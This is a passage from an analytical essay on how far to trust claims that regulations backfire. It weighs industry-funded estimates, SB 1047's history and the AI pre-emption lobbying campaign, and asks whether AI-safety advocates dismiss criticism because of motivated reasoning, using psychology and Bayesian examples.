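Tobacco companies also paid for estimates of the amount of smuggling. *Tobacco industry data on illicit tobacco trade* (Gallagher, Evans-Reeves and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 35 assessments of these estimates by assessors without industry funding. In 31, the assessors found that the industry's figures were higher than comparable independent ones, by 17 to 337 per cent. One of the 31 found that the industry's figures were too low in five countries and too high in eleven.

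Some of the errors came from how researchers collected the data. A common method is to pick up discarded packets and count the foreign ones, but this can't distinguish a smuggled packet from one a traveller bought legally abroad. Surveyors also worked mainly in cities, where illicit tobacco is probably more common. A website sponsored by British American Tobacco applied the results of a five-city survey to the whole of Australia.

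Other figures were accurate but misleading. Suppose smokers buy 100 million packets a year, of which 10 million are illicit, and a tax rise cuts the total to 75 million and illicit sales to 9 million. Illicit sales have fallen by a tenth, but a company can truthfully say that the illicit share of the market has risen from 10 to 12 per cent.

The accounting firm KPMG produced annual estimates of illicit trade for the tobacco industry. In 2012 it switched from counting packets to counting cigarettes, which made illicit trade look larger. According to one assessment, it seems to have done so only in some countries, where governments were considering new tobacco rules, including Britain, which was discussing standardised packaging. This is the most suspicious finding, because honest mistakes would be unlikely to coincide with proposed rules in this way.

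Gallagher and colleagues warn that assessors may have concentrated on reports that already looked doubtful, so 31 out of 35 isn't the error rate of industry data in general. Gilmore co-wrote both this review and the policy dystopia paper, so the two aren't fully independent. The review also concerns how much smuggling there is, not what causes it. A tax can increase smuggling even if the industry's estimate of the total is three times too high.

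### Forecasts of what rules will cost

Industries outside tobacco have a reputation for predicting ruin from rules that turn out to be cheap. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared regulators' forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace rules, with later studies of what the rules cost, but did not test industry's forecasts. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviews similar studies, including a count by the White House's Office of Management and Budget and one by Hart Hodges, who did look at industry's forecasts.

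| Study | Whose forecasts | Too high | Too low | Accurate or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | Regulators | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Office of Management and Budget | Regulators | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Hodges | Industry | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The best-known case is the American programme to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. Early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the beginning of 1999 a permit to emit a ton cost about $150 (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999). In another case, officials expected a strict limit on a toxic chemical in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers adapted and destroyed three.

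Some cost forecasts have also been too low. The working paper lists a ban on the pesticide aldicarb and a safety rule for powered work platforms among the rules that cost more than regulators expected. An American rule requiring an extra brake light on cars cost about twice the forecast. Officials left batteries and fluorescent lamps out of their cost estimates for some hazardous-waste rules. When they later exempted these items, they estimated the saving at $200 million.

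A low final cost doesn't always discredit the people who predicted a high one. Steelmakers spent far less than expected on a 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many didn't fully comply, so workers also got less protection. Similarly, if an industry's protests postpone a rule for two years and engineers find a cheaper method in the meantime, the original forecast will look much too high, although it might have been about right had the rule taken effect at once.

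Simpson also objects that forecasts can be right on average and still be too high most of the time. Suppose nine rules in ten cost $50 million and the tenth costs $550 million. An agency that always forecasts the average, $100 million, will be too high for nine rules in ten. It would have about a 28 per cent chance (0.9 multiplied by itself 12 times) of making 12 high forecasts in a row, as Hodges found.

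A fairer test compares what industry and regulators predicted for the same rules. In a 1980 study of five rules that Simpson describes, industry overestimated capital costs for four of the rules and the Environmental Protection Agency for three. A difference of one rule shows very little. Industry probably exaggerates, but these studies support that conclusion less firmly than people who cite them usually think. Regulators' forecasts of benefits are also unreliable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites later reviews in which 10 of 22 benefit forecasts were at least 25 per cent too high and six were too low.

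### SB 1047 and what followed

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, is the best AI case for comparing predictions with a bill's text. Before training a model, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also lists annual audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

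Opponents predicted that the bill would hurt start-ups and open models. In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate the open-source community, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might switch off. But the bill that reached Governor Newsom required developers to shut down only models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would not have had to disable copies that others had downloaded.

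Most start-ups would have been exempt as well. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill covered models that took 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train, and modified versions only if the modifications cost at least $10 million. Critics had a better case against the early drafts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes a version that also covered models developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as those above the computing threshold, which might have included much cheaper models as methods improved.

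Opponents who said that the bill would regulate start-ups were mostly wrong, but those who said that it might deprive start-ups of free models could have been right. Under the final text, the attorney general could have held developers liable for harm, and a company such as Meta might have stopped giving its best models away to avoid that risk.

A sincere critic should soften a claim when legislators fix the problem behind it, as Anthropic did. It first opposed the bill, but after amendments it wrote to Newsom in August that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain. The AI Now Institute calls this waffling, but a company with sincere objections would have acted in much the same way.

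The institute has a stronger complaint about OpenAI. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that regulation was "essential", and 15 months later his company opposed SB 1047. Those positions are compatible, because Altman had asked for a federal licensing agency and OpenAI objected partly that a state was making rules that should be federal. They are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's later request for a shield from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation, which it made after the federal government had lost interest in safety rules. OpenAI seems to change its position to suit its audience, though it might also have learned something in two years about how licensing would work.

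Newsom made a backfire argument of his own in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He warned that by focusing on the largest models the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. The bill would backfire in this way only if people became so careless about small models that the added danger outweighed whatever the bill achieved with large ones. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Newsom also worried about burdening California's leading AI companies.

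A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and so leaves out the same small models. If the false sense of security had been his main objection, he should have vetoed that bill too. It seems more likely that he cared more about the burden on companies, since SB 53 requires neither audits nor the ability to shut models down. He could reply that a law requiring only disclosure is less likely to give the public a false sense of security, because people would expect less protection from it.

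Nobody can test the predictions about SB 1047 directly, because it never took effect. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. That is evidence against the prediction that SB 53 would drive them away, but SB 1047's opponents were predicting the effects of a stricter law. One baseline is Newsom's figure, repeated by Digital Trends, that 32 of the top 50 AI companies were in California. If that number fell, researchers would still need to show that the companies left because of the law rather than rents or taxes.

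### The campaign for a single federal rule

After SB 53, opponents of state AI laws concentrated on federal pre-emption, in which Congress passes a national law that overrides state laws. Tobacco companies used the same tactic in the 1980s and 1990s, when they sought state laws that stopped towns from passing stricter ones. The resemblance suggests that opponents of state AI laws may be insincere, but a company that sells the same product in 50 states has an honest reason to want one set of rules. Its willingness to accept a national law as strict as the state laws it wants to remove is a better test of its sincerity.

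The super PAC Leading the Future, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, has been the main electoral force behind pre-emption since August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that it raised $125 million in its first few months. Besides Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, its donors included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway. It has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, can run advertisements without disclosing who paid for them.

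The super PAC Leading the Future has changed the emphasis of its public message. In April 2026 its strategist Zac Moffatt spoke of "pro-innovation candidates" and a national framework (Fox News, *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). By September he was praising policies that "protect workers, families, and communities" (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). After the November election another spokesman talked about the coalition needed to pass "frontier lab safety". Voters had meanwhile turned against the industry, and two-thirds said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

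These statements show a campaign adapting to its audience, but they don't contradict one another, and none is a backfire claim. Comparing what the Democratic and Republican arms told voters about the same law would reveal more. The non-profit's advertisements would too, if its donors were known.

The network's backers do make backfire arguments, including the one that regulation entrenches incumbents, but one of its donors, Greg Brockman, is the president of an incumbent, OpenAI. If he believed that safety rules would shield OpenAI from competition, he would be paying to remove his own company's protection. He might do so out of public spirit, or because he expects a lenient federal law to suit OpenAI even better, but a simpler explanation is that he expects strict rules to cost OpenAI money. The entrenchment argument fits the interests of Andreessen, who invests in start-ups, much better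 than it fits Brockman's.

Much of the network's influence doesn't depend on persuading anyone that rules backfire. It spent about $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, told Wired that the network wanted to "intimidate" legislators. The network's opponents also spent heavily, including $15 million from Public First to support Bores.

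The money bought less than it might seem. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won, but many held safe seats. The group also helped Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Conway said he wouldn't donate again. The dispute over pre-emption continued after the election. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that the network plans to spend again in 2028.

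### People who make the same claims without the same interest

Many people who say that AI rules could backfire have no connection to Leading the Future. In August 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains language models and gives them away, joined Mozilla and Hugging Face in raising concerns about SB 1047's effect on open-source development. The academics who found that Google and Facebook gained ground after the GDPR weren't selling anything, and neither was the Internet Governance Project, which largely agreed with Huang about export controls. If the industry's claims were only a lobbying device, these people and groups would have little reason to reach similar conclusions independently.

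Independence is a matter of degree, though. Small developers don't want to protect large ones, but they want to avoid costs. Li is a distinguished academic, but she had also recently founded a start-up, World Labs, with money from Andreessen's firm. Academics can also repeat a claim they got from industry, in which case their agreement adds little to the original evidence.

An interested party may also know things that nobody else does. In the working paper, Harrington and colleagues describe a study of American water-pollution rules in the 1970s, in which companies supplied virtually all the comments on specific costs and emission limits. Environmental groups commented rarely and in general terms. Regulators then loosened the rules and raised their cost estimates. They may have given in to pressure or learned from engineers who ran the factories that their first estimates were too low.

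AI regulators are in a similar position, because developers have most of the information about how much a safety test costs or how long it delays a release. Gallagher and colleagues recommend taxing tobacco companies and paying independent researchers to produce the estimates. The same arrangement could work for AI, but the researchers would also need to see the developers' accounts.

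## Evidence that safety advocates dismiss backfire criticism for motivated reasons

AI companies may gain if people believe that a safety rule will backfire, while someone who has worked on AI safety for ten years may lose a great deal if that work backfired. Critics usually accuse such advocates of motivated reasoning rather than lying. Psychologists have studied motivated reasoning in experiments for decades.

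### How people reason towards a conclusion they want

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, the wish to reach the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular answer. People with a directional goal try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't. Their goal biases which memories and rules for judging evidence they use, but they feel objective because they don't notice that they have searched selectively.

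In a 1987 experiment, Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. The men showed no such difference, although those who liked caffeine presumably started with much the same opinion of it as the women who liked it.

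Kunda also describes a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and one that it didn't. Each side criticised the unwelcome study for flaws such as small samples or missing controls, and came away with more extreme views. But the experimenters had given them a list of criticisms, and before they handed it out, everyone who had read a single study moved towards its conclusion. People seem to accept unwelcome evidence when they have no answer to it, so a community that has ready answers makes such evidence easier to reject.

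Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 that people also examine unwelcome evidence for longer. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes a summary of their experiments by the psychologist Dan Gilbert. Participants put saliva on a strip that supposedly tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some that green meant they had the deficiency and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants hoping for green stared at it much longer before they accepted the result.

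In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards, nearly all of them unfavorable, and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept turning. The extra cards were real evidence and there was nothing wrong with reading them, but the participants who liked him were applying a stricter test to a conclusion they didn't want.

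### What safety advocates stand to lose

The best-paid jobs in the field are at the companies that critics say should not exist. One researcher who commented on *What just happened?* thought he could probably earn ten times as much in a capabilities job. Ngo says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

People who have never worked at Anthropic can also have a financial stake in its success. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their fortunes. One estimate that effective altruists were discussing in 2026 suggested this could come to about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) had ever disbursed. The money depends on the share price and may never arrive. But a commenter under Ngo's post expected that if Anthropic gave away $5 billion in a year, it would go to people who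 already had status or who courted the donors. So the director of a safety charity has some reason not to conclude, at least in public, that founding Anthropic was a mistake.

Friendships also give safety advocates a motive to dismiss backfire criticism. The best-documented case in this small field is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, whose staff included housemates of Open Philanthropy's head. People also want their work to have mattered. Ngo thinks many in the field long to have an important influence on events, and favour arguments that justify trying.

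Employers can also discourage criticism directly. A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the team blocked or edited public remarks that might cause controversy, and that anyone who caused it could expect a stern email or a meeting. Researchers were told that if outsiders asked about extinction, they should call such talk science fiction and promise that DeepMind's AI would be safe. The commenter says that months of internal advocacy softened this policy, but that their old training still keeps them from saying more. The policy suppressed talk of danger rather than backfire, but an outsider could easily have mistaken the researchers' silence for agreement.

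Some of the social pressure works against the laboratories. Habryka says that in his circle, having worked on capabilities at a laboratory is "a pretty big hit to your reputation", and another commenter avoids close friendships with anyone who works at one. Someone who wants to be liked in such a circle gains by accepting the backfire charge. Other participants said that elsewhere, former laboratory staff were the ones who got podcast appearances and respect.

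Safety advocates also have a powerful reason to get the answer right, since they expect to die if they are wrong. The researcher who turned down the higher salary made this point. Kunda reviews several experiments in which people showed less bias when they had to justify their judgements to others, though in some of them this worked only if people knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. But high stakes don't remove the desire to reach a particular conclusion. In a study of arguments about raising the drinking age, the people who cared most about the issue thought harder about both sides and still found more to criticise in the side they opposed. Kunda notes that the study only suggests an effect, because the people who cared most also started with more extreme views.

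### First-hand accounts

While writing his history, Ngo reread an old post that criticised the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies. He found that he had given it a strong downvote, which counts for more than an ordinary one on LessWrong. He thinks he did this because he feared alienating OpenAI, and he now feels "viscerally horrified" by how sycophantic he was.

He describes his reaction to Sam Altman's overhang argument as "flinching away" from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman's claims at face value. He did not feel that Altman had been lying about his motives until he learned of Altman's plans for new chip factories. This closely resembles Kunda's description of a person avoiding a conclusion by not looking for the evidence. Altman may not have been lying, since he could have changed his mind or held both views without noticing the conflict.

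People's memories of their own motives are imperfect evidence. Ngo is describing how the field went wrong, and an example of him making the same mistake supports his account. He may also be judging his old vote by what he has since learned about OpenAI. Still, the downvote is on record, and he gains little by admitting it.

A commenter whom others in the discussion identify as Jan Kulveit, of the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, explained why such habits persist. At a retreat in early 2023, he says, the group discussed giving language models room to write out their thoughts and better software for acting as agents. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing and went back to theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He argues that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken", and that the group would probably have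 grown and become famous if it had pursued the ideas.

The group's funding has improved since 2026, and it may have struggled earlier for other reasons. Outsiders also can't easily reward restraint. Anyone can claim to have suppressed a brilliant idea, and, as another participant remarked, having an idea is a small part of making it work. One suggestion was to post an encrypted fingerprint of each idea and reveal the text after someone else publishes it. A commenter had considered this but thought that proving an idea was good would take too much writing, and perhaps experimenting.

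Kulveit thinks people's beliefs drift until the rewarding option looks harmless or even helpful. He doesn't think many people knowingly endanger the world for a salary. Clever people, in his view, are not immune and just produce cleverer justifications. If he is right, a safety advocate whose incentives led them to dismiss a backfire argument will usually be able to give good reasons for dismissing it.

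### The critic is a shill, or denies the risk

An advocate can dismiss a backfire argument by pointing out who is making it. Some critics do have money at stake, as Huang did in chip exports and Andreessen does in start-ups. This reply is much weaker against Habryka, who helped build the community and closed an office he ran partly because of his doubts, or against Ngo, who spent years at two of the companies he now criticises. If anything, both had career reasons to keep quiet.

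Another reply is that the critic doesn't take the danger seriously. This is true of some critics of the industry's warnings, but Ngo calls the alignment problem "real and extremely important". The reply is also incomplete when the critic does deny the risk, because a sceptic may still know whether warnings of extinction brought investors into AI. The danger matters only in judging whether bringing advanced AI forward would increase the harm that safety advocates fear. It wouldn't if advanced AI were harmless, but safety advocates believe it is dangerous, so they can't dismiss the criticism on that ground.

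In both cases, people are rejecting an argument on grounds they would think weak if used against a safety warning. An Anthropic employee who says that AI could kill everyone is also an interested party, and many who support such warnings rightly ask sceptics to consider them anyway.

### Credit for the good, doubt about the bad

The most respectable reason given for dismissing backfire criticism is that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. That is often true, but an advocate who says it only about harms is being inconsistent. One of Ngo's commenters called this "accounting fraud", because it treats the good effects of a decision as caused by the decision and the bad ones as inevitable.

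Suppose a laboratory publishes a training method. Each month that developers have it, the method prevents 10 harmful incidents by making models behave better, but leads to 15 others by attracting investment in more powerful models. The laboratory's responsibility for these effects depends on when someone else would have published the method.

| What would have happened otherwise | Incidents prevented | Incidents added | Net effect |
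|---|---|---|---|
| A rival publishes the method 6 months later | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| Nobody else publishes it for 2 years | 240 | 360 | +120 |
| Benefits counted over 2 years, harms called inevitable | 240 | 0 | −240 |

With other numbers, the method could do more good than harm, and both of the first two rows would show that. Only the last row can make a harmful decision look beneficial, because it assumes both that the rival exists and that it doesn't.

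A 2026 discussion among effective altruists included something close to motivated dismissal. One participant credited the movement with better-staffed safety institutes and evaluation groups, and argued that even if these would have come anyway, it was good to have them sooner. That is reasonable, but the same reasoning applies to ChatGPT, which also came sooner. The participant did, however, list speeding up AI among the possible harms.

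Benefits and harms can have different counterfactuals. A rival might have copied the profitable part of a method and left out the part that made it safe. For RLHF, though, the same training does both. Another of Ngo's commenters argued that the difference more often counts against the advocates. Companies already want to fix faults that annoy customers, so they would eventually have done the commercially useful safety work, but they had no reason to work on obscure problems that affect only future systems. On this view, the research that sped AI up most is also the research whose benefits were most likely to arrive anyway. The reply was that a fault may be obvious enough for a company to start work on it long before it is obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution, so starting early might still help.

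Ngo wants a stricter rule. He would treat any appeal to counterfactuals that are very hard to judge as a rationalisation by default, unless the speaker has shown unusual integrity, for instance by criticising an employer. This goes too far, because nearly every decision about AI depends on counterfactuals like these, including a decision to leave a laboratory, and a critic could use the rule to dismiss any defence without considering it. A commenter objected that enforcing it would require a great deal of conformity and rule out too many plans that might do good. Requiring people to use the same counterfactual for benefits and harms, or to explain why they use different ones, would catch the abuse without stopping anyone from making the argument.

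One participant also pointed out that people who joined AI companies to advance alignment faster than capabilities now often say it will be good to have people like themselves in charge. He called this shift in justification an "amber flag". Another answered that parts of the community had talked from early on about giving careful people decisive power, so the aim wasn't new for everyone. What individuals wrote before joining would show which of them changed their reasons.

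Ngo also finds a contradiction in some advocates' argument that language models were a safer path than DeepMind's reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error for reward. Alignment researchers at all three leading laboratories then added reinforcement learning to language models, which he takes as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. The argument may have been convenient, but a person could sincerely think it safer to adjust a model that has learned from human writing than to train an agent from scratch by reward alone.

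### Safety advocates' own backfire arguments

Safety advocates also make backfire arguments. Carl Shulman, a former MIRI researcher, has argued that a pause in AI development would achieve much more if it came later. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he called it "even worse" that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might give up the chance of pausing when it matters more. An early pause that achieved less than a late one would still be worth having, and would backfire only if it reduced the expected benefit of a later pause by more than its own benefit.

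If a month's pause now would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and a month's pause near the dangerous stage would lower it by 0.5, then a three-month pause now gains 0.3 points. It backfires if it shortens the later pause by more than 0.6 months, or about 18 days. With these invented figures, Shulman's worry is serious because such a small loss would cancel the gain. But the argument assumes that pausing uses up a fixed supply of public willingness, and willingness could equally grow with use. An early pause might lengthen the later one by giving governments and companies practice, or by showing voters that nothing terrible happens when AI companies slow down.

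OpenAI's two-week halt to some training in August 2026 didn't prevent a further pause in September, which is a small piece of evidence. But a single company made both decisions, a few weeks apart and after alarming incidents, so they are a poor guide to what governments would do over several years.

Anyone who thinks it is too hard to know what would have happened without ChatGPT should find it at least as hard to know how much voters will support a pause in 2030. Advocates who accept Shulman's argument because it sounds plausible can't fairly demand data from a chip company whose argument also sounds plausible. A commenter adds that Shulman is research director of Situational Awareness, an investment fund that, according to Ngo, had just invested $400 million in relieving a bottleneck in chip production. That doesn't explain why he made the argument, which he may have reached long before.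 But if a lobbyist with a similar stake said that a pause would backfire, many safety advocates would mention the stake first.

The same discussion contains a backfire argument against telling safety-minded people to quit AI companies. A commenter wrote that if everyone who is afraid leaves, the people who remain will build AI without fear. Sam Marks, who works at Anthropic, considers the case for staying as a form of political leverage "currently weak", because Anthropic already has many capabilities staff who care about safety and because employees will lose influence as AI does more of the research. He still recommends joining safety teams at AI companies, but his view of leverage deserves some weight because it doesn't serve his interests as an Anthropic employee.

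Like the overhang argument, both arguments recommend that AI companies continue their present work. It is natural to suspect motivated reasoning when a community keeps finding that caution would backfire and speed wouldn't, and many of its members earn their living from rapid AI development. But some of its members campaign for an immediate pause, so the community as a whole doesn't reason towards one conclusion.

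### A charge that fits everyone

Ngo's critics made the same accusation against him. One observed that his contrarian posts had earned him plenty of approval and probably more respect than he had at OpenAI, so he too might be following his incentives. Ngo agreed that people should be more sceptical of him because he recommends sacrifice after gaining money and prestige from OpenAI. His mistaken inference about Dario Amodei and the scaling-laws paper shows how easily a plausible explanation of someone's motives can be wrong.

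MacCoun (1998) notes that people who accuse others of bias are usually indignant, and takes their indignation as a sign that somebody has broken a norm. He cites the sociologist Robert Merton's norm of universalism, which requires scientists to judge a claim without regard to who made it. A safety advocate may fairly invoke that norm against Ngo only if the advocate doesn't call the other side's economists shills.

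The psychological evidence has a similar weakness. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s explained all the supposed evidence of motivated reasoning without appealing to motives. Someone with good reasons for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, as a physicist should be of a perpetual-motion machine. An advocate who has spent years reading about AI risk may reject a backfire argument because it conflicts with much other evidence. One of Ngo's commenters thought that honest disagreements, such as whether AI systems will do most alignment research, explain more of the dispute than self-deception does.

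To separate the two explanations, Kunda says, researchers need to compare people with opposite goals who see the same message, or people with the same goal who see opposite messages. Her 1989 study with Sherman came close to this design. Participants read that caffeine either worsened or slowed a disease, which threatened heavy users in the first version and light users in the second. In both versions, the threatened group thought the research was weaker, but still recognised which parts of the method were strong. The evidence that safety advocates dismiss backfire criticism for motivated reasons so far consists of testimony. An equivalent test would show them two matched arguments, one concluding that founding Anthropic had backfired and the other that a rule weakening Anthropic had backfired.

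### People who paid a price

Some safety researchers have acted against their supposed incentive to dismiss backfire criticism. MIRI decided to keep its research secret by default because publishing might help others make AI more capable. Models reason better when they write out their steps. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew this for more than a year before the technique became common practice, and Ngo understands that she kept fairly quiet about it for the same reason as MIRI. These cases suggest that safety researchers don't always find a reason to ignore the harm their work might do. But secrecy can also hide disappointing results, and nobody outside MIRI can check whether that, rather than danger, was why its results stayed hidden.

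Restraint doesn't always achieve much, either. A commenter who pressed EleutherAI not to publicise the same technique isn't sure doing so made any difference, and might not do it again.

Ngo names Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about it, as one of the few clear examples of integrity. Kulveit replies that Kokotajlo had an audience because he had worked at OpenAI, and that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo who had refused the job would have gone unnoticed. His departure is good evidence that one person could accept unwelcome news about his employer, but it can't show how many colleagues also accepted it and stayed silent, or how many never considered it.

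In August 2026 Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's move to the frontier of AI development. Jacob Coxon's resignation the next month weakens the suggestion that its staff can no longer object, even if his complaint was broader than Ngo's. Paul Christiano had left OpenAI years earlier to do theoretical work at a small non-profit, which a commenter cited against the idea that prestige explains his research. Ngo answered that people get most of the rewards of working at an AI company within a few years, so departures aren't very surprising. He is right that they aren't very surprising, but if both staying and leaving fit the theory, neither is evidence for it.

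## How much a speaker's motive should count

Knowing that a speaker has a motive to say a measure backfired, or to deny it, doesn't settle how much listeners should discount the claim. One view is that they should ignore the motive because it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Another is that a motive to mislead is a good reason to trust the speaker less.

### The genetic fallacy and its critics

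Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and critic, attacked a version of it in the 1940s, in a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reproduces. He wrote that the only way to find out whether a sum is right is to work through it, and that speculating about the wishes of the person who did it is foolish. A critic, he argued, has to show that someone is wrong "before you start explaining why he is wrong". Lewis found people skipping that step so often that he named the habit Bulverism.

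Logic textbooks usually teach that ad hominem arguments, which attack the speaker, are fallacies. Hitchcock disagrees in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, arguing that people who attack a speaker seldom claim to have proved the speaker's conclusion false. One of his examples is a newspaper letter in which an executive of the Fur Council of Canada listed Brigitte Bardot's convictions for inciting hatred. The press had reported no argument from Bardot against the seal hunt, only an appeal that got attention because she was famous, so it was fair to question her standing. The one-sentence statement on extinction that AI executives signed in May 2023 likewise gave no reasons. Readers had only the signatories' judgement to go on, so the signatories' interests were relevant.

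Even if Hitchcock is right that few speakers state the bad inference, a speaker can mention a motive and let the audience draw it. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that bias can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2010) discusses the circumstantial ad hominem, which accuses speakers of acting against their own advice. A child whose parent smokes may doubt that the parent's warnings about smoking are sincere, but can't conclude that cigarettes are harmless. Walton wants critics to say, among other things, whether they are claiming only that the speaker is less credible or that the speaker's conclusion is false. Newport's complaint that AI companies keep building what they call dangerous is a circumstantial ad hominem, and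 it supports at most the claim that the companies are less credible.

An accusation of bias is nearly the reverse of an accusation of hypocrisy, because the critic complains that a speaker's views fit the speaker's interests too well. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) give the example of Wilma, who says that people exaggerate the problem of acid rain, and Bob, who points out that she is a director of a coal company. They think Bob's point is reasonable, assuming Wilma hadn't told anyone about her position. But if she had called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could have called her a hypocrite for working in coal. AI executives are in the same position, since critics can dismiss their reassurances as salesmanship and their warnings as hype or hypocrisy. Krabbe and Walton argue that the accusation calls for a reply from Wilma, and that listeners must let her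 give one, for instance by citing an independent investigation.

### What an interested party's word is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, shows how both views can be right. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a measure backfired, and then hears someone say that it did. Write *t* for the probability that this speaker would say so if it were true, and *f* for the probability that the speaker would say so if it were false:

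new probability = 0.30*t* / (0.30*t* + 0.70*f*)

A company that wants the measure repealed might have a 0.95 probability of saying it backfired if it did, and a 0.85 probability if it didn't. An economist with nothing at stake might have a 0.60 probability of saying so if it did, since she could miss the effect or have no opinion, and a 0.10 probability if it didn't.

| Speaker | *t* | *f* | Probability after the speaker says it backfired | Probability after the speaker doesn't |
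|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.95 | 0.85 | 32% | 12.5% |
| Economist | 0.60 | 0.10 | 72% | 16% |

The company's statement hardly changes the probability of a backfire, because the company would probably have made it whether or not the rule had backfired. That is a reason to ignore the statement, but not to believe the opposite. The probability would fall below 30 per cent only if the company were more likely to claim a backfire when there hadn't been one than when there had.

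When a company has a strong motive to say that a measure backfired, its silence is much more informative than its claim would be. If it doesn't say so, the probability that the measure backfired falls by more than half.

Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, build a more detailed model on the same principle. In the model, what a completely biased speaker says depends only on which side the claim favours, so listeners learn nothing from it about the truth. Their example is a politician who has defended several of her party's disastrous policies. She would also praise a party policy that had worked, so listeners would be wrong to conclude that she always says the opposite of the truth. Young and de-Wit report that the model predicted how participants in two studies thought a listener should respond to claims by such speakers. However, the scenarios involved an imaginary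 country, so participants had no side of their own to defend.

Additional speakers with a stake in the outcome add less evidence than they might seem to. If ten companies made the same statement independently, each with the company's probabilities from the table, the listener's probability would rise from 30 per cent to about 57 per cent. But companies repeating their trade association's briefing don't speak independently, so the tenth statement may add nothing to the first.

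The hardest part is estimating *t* and *f* for a real speaker. Young and de-Wit cite research finding that people tend to see bias in those they disagree with. This needn't be irrational. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that chip export controls backfired, while Tom thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. They hear an unfamiliar commentator say that the controls backfired. Before he spoke, both thought there was a 50 per cent chance that he was biased and would say this whether or not it was true, and a 50 per cent chance that he was always accurate. An accurate commentator would have said it only if it were true, which Tom considers unlikely, so Tom now puts the chance of bias at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91 per cent. For Priya, the same calculation gives 53 per cent.

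Neither has made a mistake, but they now disagree about the commentator as well as the controls. Tom should still raise his estimate that the controls backfired, from 10 to 18 per cent, since the commentator may be accurate after all. If he lowers it because he now thinks the commentator is biased, he is using his prior opinion as evidence for itself. He needs other evidence of bias, such as who pays the commentator or what the commentator has said about other policies.

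### Evidence that the speaker selects

These calculations apply to claims a speaker makes without evidence. When Jensen Huang said that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, he gave no source, so Nvidia's stake was a good reason for caution. He also argued that manufacturers spoil fewer chips as they make more, which anyone with production records can check whether or not Nvidia profits from it. Lewis's advice to work through the sum applies to arguments and data like these.

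A speaker chooses which calculations to show. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed this problem using a salesman who earns a larger commission the more the buyer purchases. The salesman has several facts about the product and can hide any of them, but can't lie about them. Milgrom proved that if the buyer draws sensible conclusions from what the salesman leaves out, the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant to the purchase.

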